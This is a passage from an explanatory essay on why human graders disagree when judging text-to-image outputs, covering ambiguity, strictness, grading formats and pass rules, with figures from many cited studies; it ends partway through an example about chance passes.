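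The three graders published joint rulings without individual grades, so readers can't tell whether they disagreed at first.

Newer models handle simple exclusions such as "no umbrellas" much better. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, three commercial systems drew the excluded object in at most 12 percent of images when the prompts were built from templates, but in 28 to 55 percent when real users had written the prompts.

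### Slips of attention

A slip is a grade that the grader would change on a second look. For example, a grader might count two green books when there are three, or miss the word "no" in the question.

Graders seem to slip more often when a statement contains a negation. In *NegT2IBench*, all three graders of an image agreed on 88.3 percent of affirmative statements but only 70.2 percent of negated ones. If independent slips caused all the disagreement, each grader would be wrong about 4 percent of the time on affirmative statements and 11 percent on negated ones. The majority of three would then be wrong only about 0.5 percent of the time on affirmative statements and 3.5 percent on negated ones. Some of the disagreement probably had other causes, so 4 and 11 percent are upper estimates of the slip rates.

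This is the only source of disagreement that extra graders can nearly eliminate, as long as their slips are independent. If a sixth finger is so hard to spot that most graders miss it, the majority vote will be wrong. A more specific question helps a little by directing graders' attention to the right place.

### Vague words

Vague words such as "near" have no sharp boundary, so two graders can agree that a teacup is 20 centimetres from a box and still disagree about whether it is near the box.

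Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested DALL-E 2 on 15 relations, from "in", "on" and "near" to "helping" and "hindering". They combined each relation with five random pairs of objects or agents, such as a teacup or a monkey, to make 75 prompts. They collected 18 images for each prompt, or 1,350 images. They recruited 180 people online and excluded 11 who failed attention checks. The remaining 169 each saw the images for ten prompts and selected every image they thought matched the prompt. An average of 23 people judged each image.

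The mean match was 22 percent. "Touching" had the highest average of any relation, at 42 percent, but the images for "a child touching a bowl" averaged 87 percent and those for "a monkey touching an iguana" only 11 percent. The 42 percent average may therefore reflect differences between prompts rather than disagreement about what touching means.

If a share p of graders accept an image, two graders picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.77 when p is 87 percent and 0.80 when it is 11 percent, but only 0.51 when it is 42 percent. People therefore largely agreed about the prompts with 87 and 11 percent acceptance, and the 42 percent is an average over images that most people accepted and images that most rejected. Conwell and Ullman suspect that the child and the bowl did well because the model's training data contained many similar pictures.

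People accepted images of agents acting on something 28 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for images of objects in a spatial relation. The researchers suggest that when a relation is abstract, such as "helping", viewers persuade themselves that the image matches. Someone who sees one robot touching another above the words "a robot helping a robot" may think, "Well, I guess this *could* be helping, if..." and imagine the rest of the story.

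To test whether the prompt shapes what graders see, Conwell and Ullman propose showing people the images without the prompt and asking them either to describe what they see or to choose among several relations. If many people accept a picture as "helping" with the prompt but few choose "helping" without it, the prompt shaped what they saw. The choice among relations would be the better test, because someone who writes "two robots" may still see one as helping the other. They offer the idea tentatively and report no such test.

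Graders can agree even when a prompt contains a vague word. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with DALL-E 3, the next version of the model, after rewording 25 of the 75 prompts. On average, more than 80 percent of people accepted the images for "near", "on" and "in". "Near" is as vague as before, but if the model puts the cup right beside the box, graders don't have to decide how close counts as near.

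These high figures don't extend to spatial relations in general. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) tested the same model with prompts such as a potato under a spoon. None of the relations, negations or numbers they tested reliably scored above 50 percent.

The criterion can be vague even if the prompt is clear. The graders in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* had to decide whether an object fitted the scene. For an employee who "absorbed every instruction like a sponge", the model drew a sponge in the office. One grader thought an office could plausibly contain a sponge, and the other thought it didn't belong there. For a woman wondering what her absent cat was doing, the model drew a framed photograph of a cat on her counter. One grader considered this a good way to show an absent cat, while the other thought no cat should appear.

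When graders disagree about whether a cup is near a box, adding more graders would give a better estimate of how many people consider it near, but would not settle whether it is near. Better-informed graders wouldn't settle it either, because nobody has expert knowledge of "near". A clearer criterion can set a boundary, such as counting the cup as near if the gap is no wider than the cup. "Helping" is harder to define this way, since any list of visible signs will leave out some kinds of help.

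### Prompts with two readings

In the prompt "a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat", either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) calls this syntactic ambiguity, where a sentence has more than one possible grammatical structure, each with a different meaning. *FairQueue* (2024) has a similar example, "the mouse looks at the cat standing on rug". *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) provides a benchmark of such prompts, including "The girl waved at the old man and woman", where the woman may or may not be old.

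A grader may settle on one reading of an ambiguous prompt without noticing the other. Suppose a model puts the hat on the cat in 50 images and on the man in another 50. One grader passes only the first 50 and the other passes only the second 50. Both report a pass rate of 50 percent, but they disagree on every image and their kappa is −1.

When a prompt is ambiguous, asking a hundred graders would show which reading is more popular, but that may not be what the writer meant. The grading criterion has to specify one reading or accept both. If it specifies one after the model has received the ambiguous prompt, an image can fail just because the model followed the other reading, so it is fairer to fix the prompt first. *CCG Diffusion* describes TIED, a system in which a language model resolves the ambiguity with the user before the image model runs. Researchers who take prompts from real users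 can't always ask what they meant, so *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a large collection of human grades, includes a label for whether a prompt is meaningful.

### Partial success

An image partly succeeds when it meets some of the required conditions and misses others, as both pears did. This can happen in more ways when a prompt makes several demands. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of image models by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, reports that models that are accurate when a prompt involves only negation, counting or spatial relations do far worse when a prompt combines them.

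Graders can mostly agree about an image that is only partly right. Fu and colleagues reversed familiar prompts to get unusual ones, such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger", and examined the images that fewer than 20 percent of people had accepted. Most of the errors were wrong relations or swapped roles, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit. That image shows both animals and a chase, but it gets the most important part of the prompt wrong. Because the researchers examined only images that most people had rejected, their analysis can't show how often graders disagree about partly correct images.

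Graders can more easily disagree when the missing part seems minor or the image doesn't make clear whether it is there, as with the turkeys' screen door. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) counted a detail as correct if the image didn't show it, for instance because of cropping. The two turkey images with a screen would pass under this rule and fail under the opposite one. Graders can apply either rule consistently if they know it in advance.

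*UniEval* (2025) instead gives graders a separate label, "between success and failure", and leaves those answers out of the score. This avoids arbitrary verdicts, but the score covers only the cases graders found clear.

Adding graders or using subject experts doesn't settle how much an error should count. The grading criterion has to specify which parts are essential, and even then graders can disagree if one of those parts is vague.

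### Missing knowledge

Graders who don't know what a thing should look like may pass a bad picture of it or fail a good one. Johnson and colleagues held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in India to write criteria for images of six culturally important objects. For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops graded 50 generated images. A second researcher, who hadn't taken part in the workshops, then applied the same written criteria.

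Some of the graders' disagreements came only from the wording of the criteria. One criterion required a guide cane to have "sections that are a white color", and the second grader took the plural to mean at least two. The writer meant that one white section was enough, so changing the wording to "at least one section" would fix the problem.

Another criterion prohibited "heavy embellishment" on a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala. The two graders agreed on only 58 percent of the images. The workshop leader knew that participants accepted decoration on the woven gold border but not on the body of the saree. The second grader thought the rule forbade all decoration. Rewording the criterion to distinguish the border from the body would give other graders this knowledge, but only someone who already had it could make the change.

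Agreement on the final verdict ranged from 64 percent for the guide cane to 100 percent for the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. The workshop leader had failed all 50 boat images, so the perfect score doesn't show that outsiders can judge these boats. Someone who failed every image without looking would have matched the workshop leader on all the boats, 92 percent of the braille notetakers and 60 percent of the guide canes. The second set of graders did about as well, matching on 88 percent of the notetakers and 64 percent of the canes.

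As in the Irn-Bru example, adding graders with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't help. Better-informed graders avoid these mistakes but still disagree about some images. Workshop participants from the communities disagreed on 13 percent of the boat images and 63 percent of the images of Pallanguzhi, a traditional board game. They were judging whether an image was fit to show, which depends on personal standards as well as knowledge.

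A grading form can also let people say they don't know. *UniEval* has a label for "lacking knowledge to judge", and other forms offer "Unsure", which gives researchers more information than a guess would.

### Different standards of strictness

Two graders who see the same details, understand the criterion the same way and know the subject equally well can still need different amounts of evidence before they pass an image. For example, one might accept a slightly orange cup as red when the other wouldn't.

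Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, separates what people can see from where they set the bar. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who check online posts for rule violations. Each person builds up an impression of the post, called the signal, and reports a violation when the signal exceeds a personal threshold. For generated images, the signal is how well the image seems to meet the criterion, and the threshold is how strong this impression must be for a pass. (Psychologists sometimes call the threshold a "criterion", but it is separate from the stated condition that an image must meet.)

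To measure the two separately, researchers need images with known answers. A hit is a correct image that the grader passes, and a false alarm is an incorrect image that the grader passes. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, uses these formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

β = exp(−0.5 × (Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)) × d′)

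Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The grader's sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who passes correct and incorrect images equally often. The grader's threshold is described by β, which is 1 for a neutral grader, below 1 for a lenient one and above 1 for a strict one.

Suppose three graders each judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect images.

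| Grader | Correct images passed | Incorrect images passed | Total passed | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 69 | 7 | 76 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A and B tell correct images from incorrect ones equally well, but B sets a higher bar for passing an image. C, like A, favors neither passing nor failing, but is much worse at telling correct images from incorrect ones. The totals don't show this, because they are similar for A and C and different for B. Telling B to pass more of the doubtful images could bring B's grades into line with A's. It wouldn't help C, who needs more time, more knowledge or a better view of the images.

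If the correct answers aren't known, the direction of the disagreements can suggest whether two graders differ in strictness or in what they see. If they get the same impression of every image and differ only in strictness, the lenient grader passes everything the strict one passes, so whenever they disagree, the lenient grader is the one who passed the image. If they see different things, each sometimes passes an image that the other fails. Graders can also mark the faulty areas of an image, as they did for visual defects in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. Two people who mark the same area but give different grades probably differ in strictness.

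The theory has limits with borderline images because nobody knows the correct answer for them. *Fairness On The Ground* also warns that the model estimates thresholds wrongly when signals form three clusters instead of two. Signals from generated images could easily form three clusters, for clear successes, partial successes and clear failures.

The Conwell and Ullman data suggest that graders vary a good deal in strictness. In their statistical model, a person one standard deviation more lenient than average had about twice the average person's odds of accepting an image. This estimate may overstate the variation, because each person saw only ten of the 75 prompts and the model only partly accounted for how well DALL-E 2 had done on those ten.

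Adding graders makes the average less dependent on one unusually strict person, but a thousand lenient graders will still pass more images than a thousand strict ones. A clearer criterion, with examples that barely pass and barely fail, gives everyone a common threshold. Expertise in the subject doesn't provide that threshold, since two experts on cups can disagree about how orange a cup can be and still count as red.

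### Is disagreement an error or information?

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of ways to combine grades, says that people who label data online are often unreliable, and that turning their noisy labels into accurate ones is arguably the most important part of designing a labeling project. On this view, each image has a right answer, and a good average cancels out the different errors graders make. *EvalMuse-40K* follows this approach by averaging three to six graders' scores into one final label.

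The average of many people's grades can be far more reliable than one person's grade. When Fu and colleagues repeatedly split their graders into two random groups, the groups' average scores for the images had a correlation of 0.91. If each group had 15 people, as in their main yes/no experiment, the standard formula for combining measurements implies a correlation of only about 0.40 between two individual graders.

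But a stable average can still be wrong, just as the more popular reading of the top-hat prompt may not be what its writer meant. A tie-breaking vote can also be wrong. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), two people judged whether images of humanlike characters were hateful, and they disagreed on 141 of the 7,956 images made from text prompts. A third person broke the ties, labelling 74 of these images hateful and 67 not hateful. The study attributes the disagreements mainly to ambiguous cues such as colours or clothing, and rarely to explicit ones such as a noose. A different third grader might well have labelled the ambiguous images differently.

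The opposite view is that disagreement shows where the criterion is unclear. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites earlier work on "harnessing disagreement" and "embracing ambiguity". In Johnson and colleagues' work, for example, disputes over white sections and heavy embellishment showed which words to change. Averaging the grades would have hidden both problems. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* kept its 588 disputed images in a separate set and released them with both graders' labels so that other researchers can study the disputes.

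One argument for averaging grades is that some disagreements come from carelessness, so a researcher who looks for meaning in every disagreement will end up rewriting good criteria because of mistakes. Having graders regrade the disputed images and give reasons separates many mistakes from real differences, but it takes time. Benchmarks and bets also need a final verdict, even when graders disagree.

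Johnson and colleagues suggest rewording a criterion repeatedly to raise agreement. This often works, but it can also make the criterion less accurate. A ban on all embellishment would probably have raised agreement on the sarees, because graders can spot decoration more easily than they can judge whether it is heavy. But it would have rejected sarees that workshop participants from Kerala considered correct.

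Disputed images may also matter little to a benchmark's overall results. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* added the disputed images back, first with one grader's labels and then with the other's, and the error rate for each type of prompt moved by at most 0.04. The paper describes the rankings of the models as almost unchanged, which slightly overstates their stability, since rank correlations were as low as 0.77.

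## How the form of the question changes the grades

The same people can agree or disagree about the same images depending on how researchers ask them to grade. Otani and colleagues raised agreement by making the labels on a scale more precise, and later researchers have replaced the scale. The best-controlled comparison is *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, which researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) published in May 2026. The same six graders used every format, so differences in agreement between formats can't come from using different people.

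The graders were professionals with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. Each comparison used 30 prompts and images from three models: FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo.

| What graders judged | Format | Alpha | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual defects | Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Visual defects | Marking the faulty regions | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
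| Rendered text | Yes/no | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| Rendered text | Scale | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Rendered text | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes/no | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes/no with reference images | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Scale with reference images | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.72 |

### Marking defects instead of rating them

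When graders rated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from defects, the highest and lowest grades were at least two points apart on 62 percent of images. Six people who all notice a fused finger can still give different grades, because each has to decide how badly it spoils the picture and which number that deserves.

In the other format, graders painted over the faulty regions with a digital brush, and the score was the share of the image's pixels they painted. They no longer had to decide how serious a defect was, and alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

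However, this score measures only the area painted, so the 0.82 doesn't measure whether graders marked the same places. Two graders who paint different parts of a picture give it the same score if the areas are equal, and a sixth finger counts for less than a large, harmless smudge in the sky. The researchers also mapped where the marks overlapped. Graders largely agreed on clear defects, but differed on how far around a defect to paint and on whether reflections or compression marks counted as defects.

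The researchers also report that extreme disagreements fell from 62 percent of images to none, but the new scoring makes this almost inevitable. A disagreement is extreme if two grades differ by at least 40 percent of the scoring range, which now requires the areas the two graders painted to differ by at least 40 percent of the picture. In the study's later test of four models, every model scored between 0.995 and 0.998 for defects, which implies that graders painted less than 1 percent of the average image.

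The researchers read those scores as a sign that recent models have largely closed the gap in suppressing such defects. Another explanation is that a badly drawn hand takes up few pixels. Graders also can't easily paint over a missing arm, and the researchers list missing objects and parts among the failures the format doesn't fully capture. The brush is good for finding where graders see defects, but its score is a poor measure of how much those defects matter.

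### Checking text word by word

For rendered text, the yes/no question was whether the words in the image matched the prompt exactly. At least one grader dissented on 29 percent of images. Suppose a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the final S is malformed. One grader accepts the S and passes the sign, while another fails it. On a scale, the same two graders might give it a 5 and a 4.

In the word-by-word format, graders marked each expected word as correct or incorrect, and also marked any gap between words where extra text appeared:

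score = max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / expected words

The two graders now give the sign 3/3 and 2/3. A sign that reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOURS" has three correct words and one faulty gap, so it also gets 2/3.

Part of the rise in alpha from 0.63 to 0.89 is therefore arithmetic, because doubt about a single letter now changes the grade less. But the graders also agreed very well on the individual words and gaps, with an alpha of 0.96 when the researchers treated each as a separate yes/no item. Word-by-word grading clearly produced more agreement than the yes/no question, but its advantage over the ordinary scale is less certain because their intervals overlap. If a customer needs the whole sign to be right, someone still has to decide whether the S is correct.

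Unwanted text in an image is a nearly objective error, but graders do worse when they have to notice it by themselves. In *TangPoetryBench* (2026), which tests images made from Chinese poems, graders could flag a picture that contained the poem's own words, title or author. They flagged 33 images, but an image-by-image check confirmed only 21 of those and found 20 others that the graders had missed.

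### Supplying reference images

The KAUST graders often didn't know what a landmark, artistic style or named character should look like. When they answered yes/no questions from memory, 63 percent of their answers were "Unsure". That share fell to 2.5 percent when the researchers added three reference images, found by automatic search, to each question, but alpha rose only from 0.47 to 0.57.

The references may have helped more than the rise in alpha from 0.47 to 0.57 suggests. If the researchers left out "Unsure" answers, which alpha allows, the 0.47 covers only the minority of cases where graders felt able to answer, while the 0.57 covers almost all cases. The interval around 0.57 is also less than half as wide as the one around 0.47, as would be expected with more answers.

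Graders who had reference pictures could see what the real thing looked like, but they still had to decide how similar an image must be to count as a match. A portrait can have Van Gogh's brush strokes without his colours, for example. Graders told the researchers that a yes/no answer was too rigid for such cases, and agreement (alpha) rose to 0.64 when they could rate the degree of similarity instead.

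Reference images can make grades less valid. If the search returns pictures of the wrong building, graders may agree more than they did when grading from memory, but all be wrong.

### Six specialists and 30 prompts

The KAUST researchers began with 20 prompts per comparison and increased this to 30 because their estimates hadn't settled. They write that the larger sample clearly separated the intervals of competing formats. This is true for the two ways of grading defects, and for yes/no against word-by-word grading of text, but the three intervals for landmarks, styles and named things all overlap. The gain from 0.47 to 0.57 could therefore be much smaller or larger in another sample, though the overlap doesn't prove that the formats are equally good.

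The study also found that the better formats gave steady results with four or five graders. These smaller groups were all drawn from the same six specialists, so the result may not hold for the public. The instructions for marking defects were kept short to resemble an online task, but people without the specialists' training would probably disagree more about what counts as a defect.

### One set of images in four formats

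Wiles and colleagues at Google had gathered much more data in 2024, though newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. They recruited 40 people, who gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours. About half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing collections. The researchers used a language model to write most of the others, so that the prompts would cover a planned list of skills.

The table gives the average alpha for each format, with the range in brackets. Each range covers the four models, or the six model pairs for side-by-side comparison.

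| Format | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts written for particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each word of the prompt | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.82) | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.72) |
| Questions about the parts | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.72) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.78) | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.59) |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.54) | 0.55 (0.49 to 0.60) |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that graders agree best when they make several small judgments about each image. On the skill-based prompts, this was true for every model. On the existing prompts, graders agreed more on the plain scale than on the questions for two of the four models, including SDXL (alpha of 0.76 against 0.57). The scale's average alpha is low mainly because of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an alpha of 0.36. Without that model, the scale averages 0.73 and the questions 0.66.

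Graders also chose "Unsure" for 30 to 37 percent of ratings in the question format, compared with 2 to 20 percent on the scale. Small questions may let people admit doubt that they would otherwise express as a middling grade. The questions may also have been bad, since a program wrote them.

Graders who saw the same thing in an image still answered differently, in ways that depended on the format. For "Some shirts and some pizzas. There are more shirts than pizzas", three graders agreed that the number of shirts was wrong but marked different words as faulty. On the scale, three graders agreed that a picture for "The raccoon holds the cat" was imperfect but gave it 2, 3 and 4. Another grader took a point off a picture that showed a giraffe standing in a field, exactly as requested, perhaps because it was in black and white.

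### Choosing between two images

Side-by-side comparison had the lowest agreement in Gecko. Gecko compared six pairs of models on each of the two prompt sets, and alpha was below 0.5 in six of those 12 comparisons.

Other studies, however, have found that comparison improves agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, graders who scored images one at a time used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s each grader gave ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Comparison removes this problem because a strict grader and a lenient one can still prefer the same image. The graders' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports higher agreement when people compared how well captions fit images.

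The likely explanation is that comparisons are harder when the two images are close. On both of Gecko's prompt sets, graders agreed best when they compared Muse, the strongest model overall, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the weakest. *DreamSync* (2023), a method for training image models, is a more extreme case. Three of its authors compared images from a model before and after the training and chose the one that better matched the prompt. All three gave the same answer for only 42.5 percent of 200 prompts, and for most prompts the raters said they couldn't tell which was better. If both images show the cup and the two green books, graders can choose only by details that the prompt never mentioned.

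### Yes/no or a scale

Fu and colleagues collected both kinds of grade for the same 750 images by DALL-E 3. For the yes/no grades, 30 people saw each of the 75 prompts with its ten images and selected every image that matched. For the scale, a separate group of 42 people rated the images one at a time from 1 to 7. (Both counts leave out people who admitted that they hadn't taken the task seriously.)

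The relations ranked in a very similar order in both formats, and those that many people accepted also got high ratings. The researchers therefore used the yes/no format for the rest of their experiments. It also required only 75 screens per person, instead of 750.

Many yes/no answers add up to something like a scale, which helps explain why they give results similar to ratings. Some people are stricter than others, so perhaps 27 of 30 would accept a clear image of a cup near a box and 15 would accept a doubtful one. Those shares, 90 and 50 percent, rank the images much as average ratings would. With only three graders, the most likely results are three yeses for the clear image and one or two for the doubtful one, which is far less precise. A study with few graders therefore loses more precision by using yes/no questions than a study with many.

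Fu and colleagues compare average results for whole relations. They don't report how well graders agreed about single images in each format, so the comparison doesn't show whether one format improved agreement. The display also differed between formats, and people who see ten images together may pass a mediocre one because the other nine are worse.

*TerraVis* comes closer to a direct test, because the same graders gave each image both kinds of grade. Agreement was 0.60 for yes/no and 0.69 for the scale on one prompt set, and 0.56 and 0.51 on the other, so neither format was ahead on both. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used Gwet's AC1 for the yes/no answers and alpha for the scale, and the two measures correct for chance differently.

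A scale can also work well if graders know what its points mean. *KnowVis* gave its three trained graders a written description of each of the five points for quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. All three gave the same grade 57 percent of the time, and they reached an alpha of 0.72 before any discussion. That alpha is far above the 0.39 for visual defects in the KAUST study, though the images and graders were different. The KAUST result is therefore evidence against only one scale for one kind of judgment, and it may be partly due to how little the graders were told about the scale.

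### Dropping the prompts that divide graders

Some prompts are hard to grade in any format. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) used a single yes/no question for the whole text and found the lowest agreement on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. Otani and colleagues' graders, who used a scale, had also agreed least on DrawBench.

Wiles and colleagues dealt with such prompts by selecting a "reliable" subset. They applied 12 tests to each prompt, one for each combination of the four models and the three formats that grade one image at a time. To pass a test, a prompt had to have less than half the disagreement of the most disputed prompt for that model and format. They kept only prompts that passed all 12. After they also removed cases in which every rating on the scale was "Unsure", 531 of about 1,000 existing prompts and 725 of about 1,000 skill-based prompts were left.

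The researchers checked the side-by-side grades, which they hadn't used for the selection, because higher agreement in the formats they had used would prove little. On the existing prompts, average alpha rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. On the skill-based prompts, the figures for the separate pairs of models average 0.55 before the selection and 0.62 after, although the paper's text gives 0.49 and 0.54. Results from the different formats also conflicted less often about which model was better.

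The drawback is that the dropped prompts aren't a random sample. In a related analysis, the existing prompts that divided graders most averaged 173 characters, while those they agreed on averaged 54. Graders mostly agreed about "a green boat" and "five cats" but disagreed about "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal" and about soup that had to be behind a cheese platter, to the left of the wine glasses and below the crackers. They agreed about a dog named Balto but not about a lion cub named Simba, possibly because people accept any dog as Balto, while some expect Simba to look like the Disney character.

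A benchmark without these prompts is a weaker test of whether models can follow long, detailed requests, which is often what people want to know. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may be easier and may leave out meaningful prompts. The label "reliable" also depends on the models that drew the pictures, because a newer model might arrange the soup and crackers clearly enough for graders to agree.

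Keeping the hard prompts and reporting their results separately would preserve this information. The sculpture prompt needs different treatment, because the meaning of "futuristic" would still be unclear even with a better model.

### Does splitting the prompt solve the problem?

*DreamSync* makes the strongest recommendation for asking small, detailed questions. After graders agreed poorly on its side-by-side question, the researchers hired outside graders, who answered about eight questions per prompt for 1,060 prompts. Agreement was 0.684. The conclusion about the model also changed, from a tie on the single question (50.08 points for the trained model and 49.92 for the original) to an improvement on the small questions (from 70.9 to 74.3 percent correct).

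The comparison doesn't fully support that advice, because the two studies differed in their graders, in whether people saw one image or two, and in how the researchers measured agreement. The KAUST result for single words is better evidence that small questions can help, since its graders stayed the same.

In *VisExMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) found that people agreed no more when grading the parts of a text than when grading the whole. Seven people graded the same 30 pairs of images and texts, some with real photographs and some with generated images. They rated each whole text from 1 to 5 and each of its parts, 460 in all, from 0 to 4. The average weighted kappa between two graders was 0.60 for the wholes and 0.56 for the parts. This doesn't prove that parts are harder to grade, because kappa falls when grades bunch near the top of the scale, and the average grade for a part across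 the full collection of 600 pairs was 3.35 out of 4. But if splitting always improved agreement by a large amount, the improvement should have appeared here.

A difficult part also stays difficult when people grade it separately. In *NegT2IBench*, graders agreed less on negated statements (Fleiss' kappa of 0.60) than on affirmative ones (0.73).

Roy and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, choose the parts and told it to omit style, medium, camera terms and moods with no visual test. An image that isn't a watercolour therefore loses no marks when the prompt asked for one. Graders judged 93 percent of the parts to be reasonable as written, which shows that those parts were clear and didn't need splitting or merging, but not that the list was complete.

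The questions in Gecko had similar gaps. For "A wood carving of an owl", graders had to say whether there was an owl, whether there was a wood carving and whether the carving was made of wood. An image of a live owl beside a wooden duck would pass all three. For a prompt that ruled out cars, images from three models got full marks on the scale and in the word-by-word format but only half marks on the questions, because one question was whether there were cars. Graders could all agree on the answer to that question and still mark down a correct image.

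The choice of parts also affects how much each error lowers the score. In one of Roy and colleagues' worked examples, the text describes a black dog on a patterned sofa beside several pillows, with a red ball near its front paws. The image shows a brown dog and no ball. The language model had split the text into 12 parts. The wrong colour makes one of them fail ("black dog"), while the missing ball makes three fail ("ball", "red ball" and "red ball near the dog's front paws"). The ball counts three times as much as the dog's colour only because of how the model divided the text. The KAUST researchers avoided some of this by not asking about an object's properties once a grader had marked the object as missing. Neither method determines whether an image with a dog of the wrong colour should pass, which depends on how someone combines the answers.

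Finally, someone has to define what each part means. Under DreamSync's instructions, graders answer "no" to "is there a man?" if the picture shows a person who may or may not be a man. This rule makes answers more uniform, but the picture is still ambiguous, and another study could just as reasonably have graders answer "yes". Without such a rule, splitting only confines the disagreement to one part. For "a robot helping a robot", graders will easily agree that there are two robots, but they will be as divided as before about whether one is helping the other.

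## From single grades to a verdict: pass rules and sample sizes

A pass rule combines many single grades into one verdict, first on whether an image passes and then on whether the model does. The choice of rule matters because graders make mistakes, and each rule increases the effect of some mistakes and cancels others. A wrong acceptance is a pass for an image that doesn't meet its criterion, and a wrong rejection is a fail for an image that does.

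### Four pass rules

Under a majority vote, an image passes if more than half of its graders pass it. Under averaging, it passes if the mean of its grades reaches a cut-off. An all-elements-correct rule passes an image only if every element of the prompt is right. A best-of-N rule passes a set of N images made from the same prompt if at least one of them is correct.

| Pass rule | Errors it magnifies | Errors it reduces |
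|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Mistakes that most graders share | Slips that one grader makes alone |
| Averaging | A single extreme grade, when there are few graders | Small errors in both directions |
| All elements correct | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances, especially of images with several faults |
| Best of N | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections, if several of the N images are correct |

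Majority voting needs a tie-breaking rule when the number of graders is even or the scale has more than two answers. *GenScale* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models draw objects at the right size relative to each other, had four people grade images on five levels. It used the most common grade and broke ties with the median. Graders could also mark an image as impossible to score. *GenScale* excluded eight of 120 pairs of original and corrected images because the graders reached no valid consensus on at least one image in the pair.

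Averaging and majority voting can give opposite verdicts on the same grades, because one extreme grade can move the average across the cut-off. Suppose an image needs at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 to pass. Grades of 2, 2 and 5 average 3, so the image passes, although two of the three graders would have failed it. Grades of 3, 3 and 1 average 2.3, so the image fails, although two of the three would have passed it.

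An all-elements-correct rule can also give a very different impression of a model than partial credit does. *GenExam* (2025), a multi-subject academic exam for image models, reports both a strict score, which counts only fully correct images, and a relaxed score, which gives partial credit. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 41.2 on the strict measure and 82.2 on the relaxed one, while the older GPT-Image-1 scored 12.6 and 62.9. The newer model's score is about 1.3 times as high with partial credit and more than three times as high under the strict rule. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that strict scores have since risen to 74.6 percent for GPT-Image-2. On *GenOlympiad*'s own harder prompts, Nano Banana Pro scores 23.9 percent.

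The strict score estimates how often someone could use an image without correcting it, and the relaxed score estimates how much of the request the model fulfilled. Neither is wrong, but a reader who sees only "82" or "41" could easily mistake one kind of score for the other.

### Extra graders for disputed images

Researchers can also collect more grades for images that graders disagree on. For *EvalMuse-40K*, graders first practised on a small set of images, and the researchers used the problems that came up to clarify the instructions. Three people then graded how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5, and a fourth person checked the quality of their work. If the three grades differed by two points or more, the researchers collected more, up to six in total. They averaged the grades to get the final score.

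Suppose the first three graders give an image 5, 4 and 2. The highest and lowest grades are three points apart, so the image gets three more grades, say 4, 2 and 2. Its average falls from 3.7 to 3.2. An image with grades of 4, 4 and 5 gets no more grades and keeps its first average.

This procedure spends most of the extra work where it can change something. The researchers report that grades differed by less than one point for 75 percent of the images, so at most a quarter could have needed more. Even if every one of those got six grades, the average would be 3.75 per image, far cheaper than six for all of them. (On a scale of whole numbers, a difference of less than one point means identical grades, so the researchers may have meant one point or less.)

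The two-point trigger for review works better for final scores than for pass/fail verdicts. With a cut-off of 4, grades of 4, 4 and 3 amount to two passes and a fail, but they don't trigger a review. A project that needs verdicts should review every image whose grades fall on both sides of the cut-off. No trigger based on disagreement will catch an image that all three graders wrongly accepted.

### How a model that never succeeds can pass

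Suppose a test has five prompts, and a model makes ten images for each. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its ten images passes, and the model passes the test if it succeeds on at least three prompts. Now suppose the model can't do the task, so all 50 images are wrong, and the one grader judging them accepts 5 percent of incorrect images.

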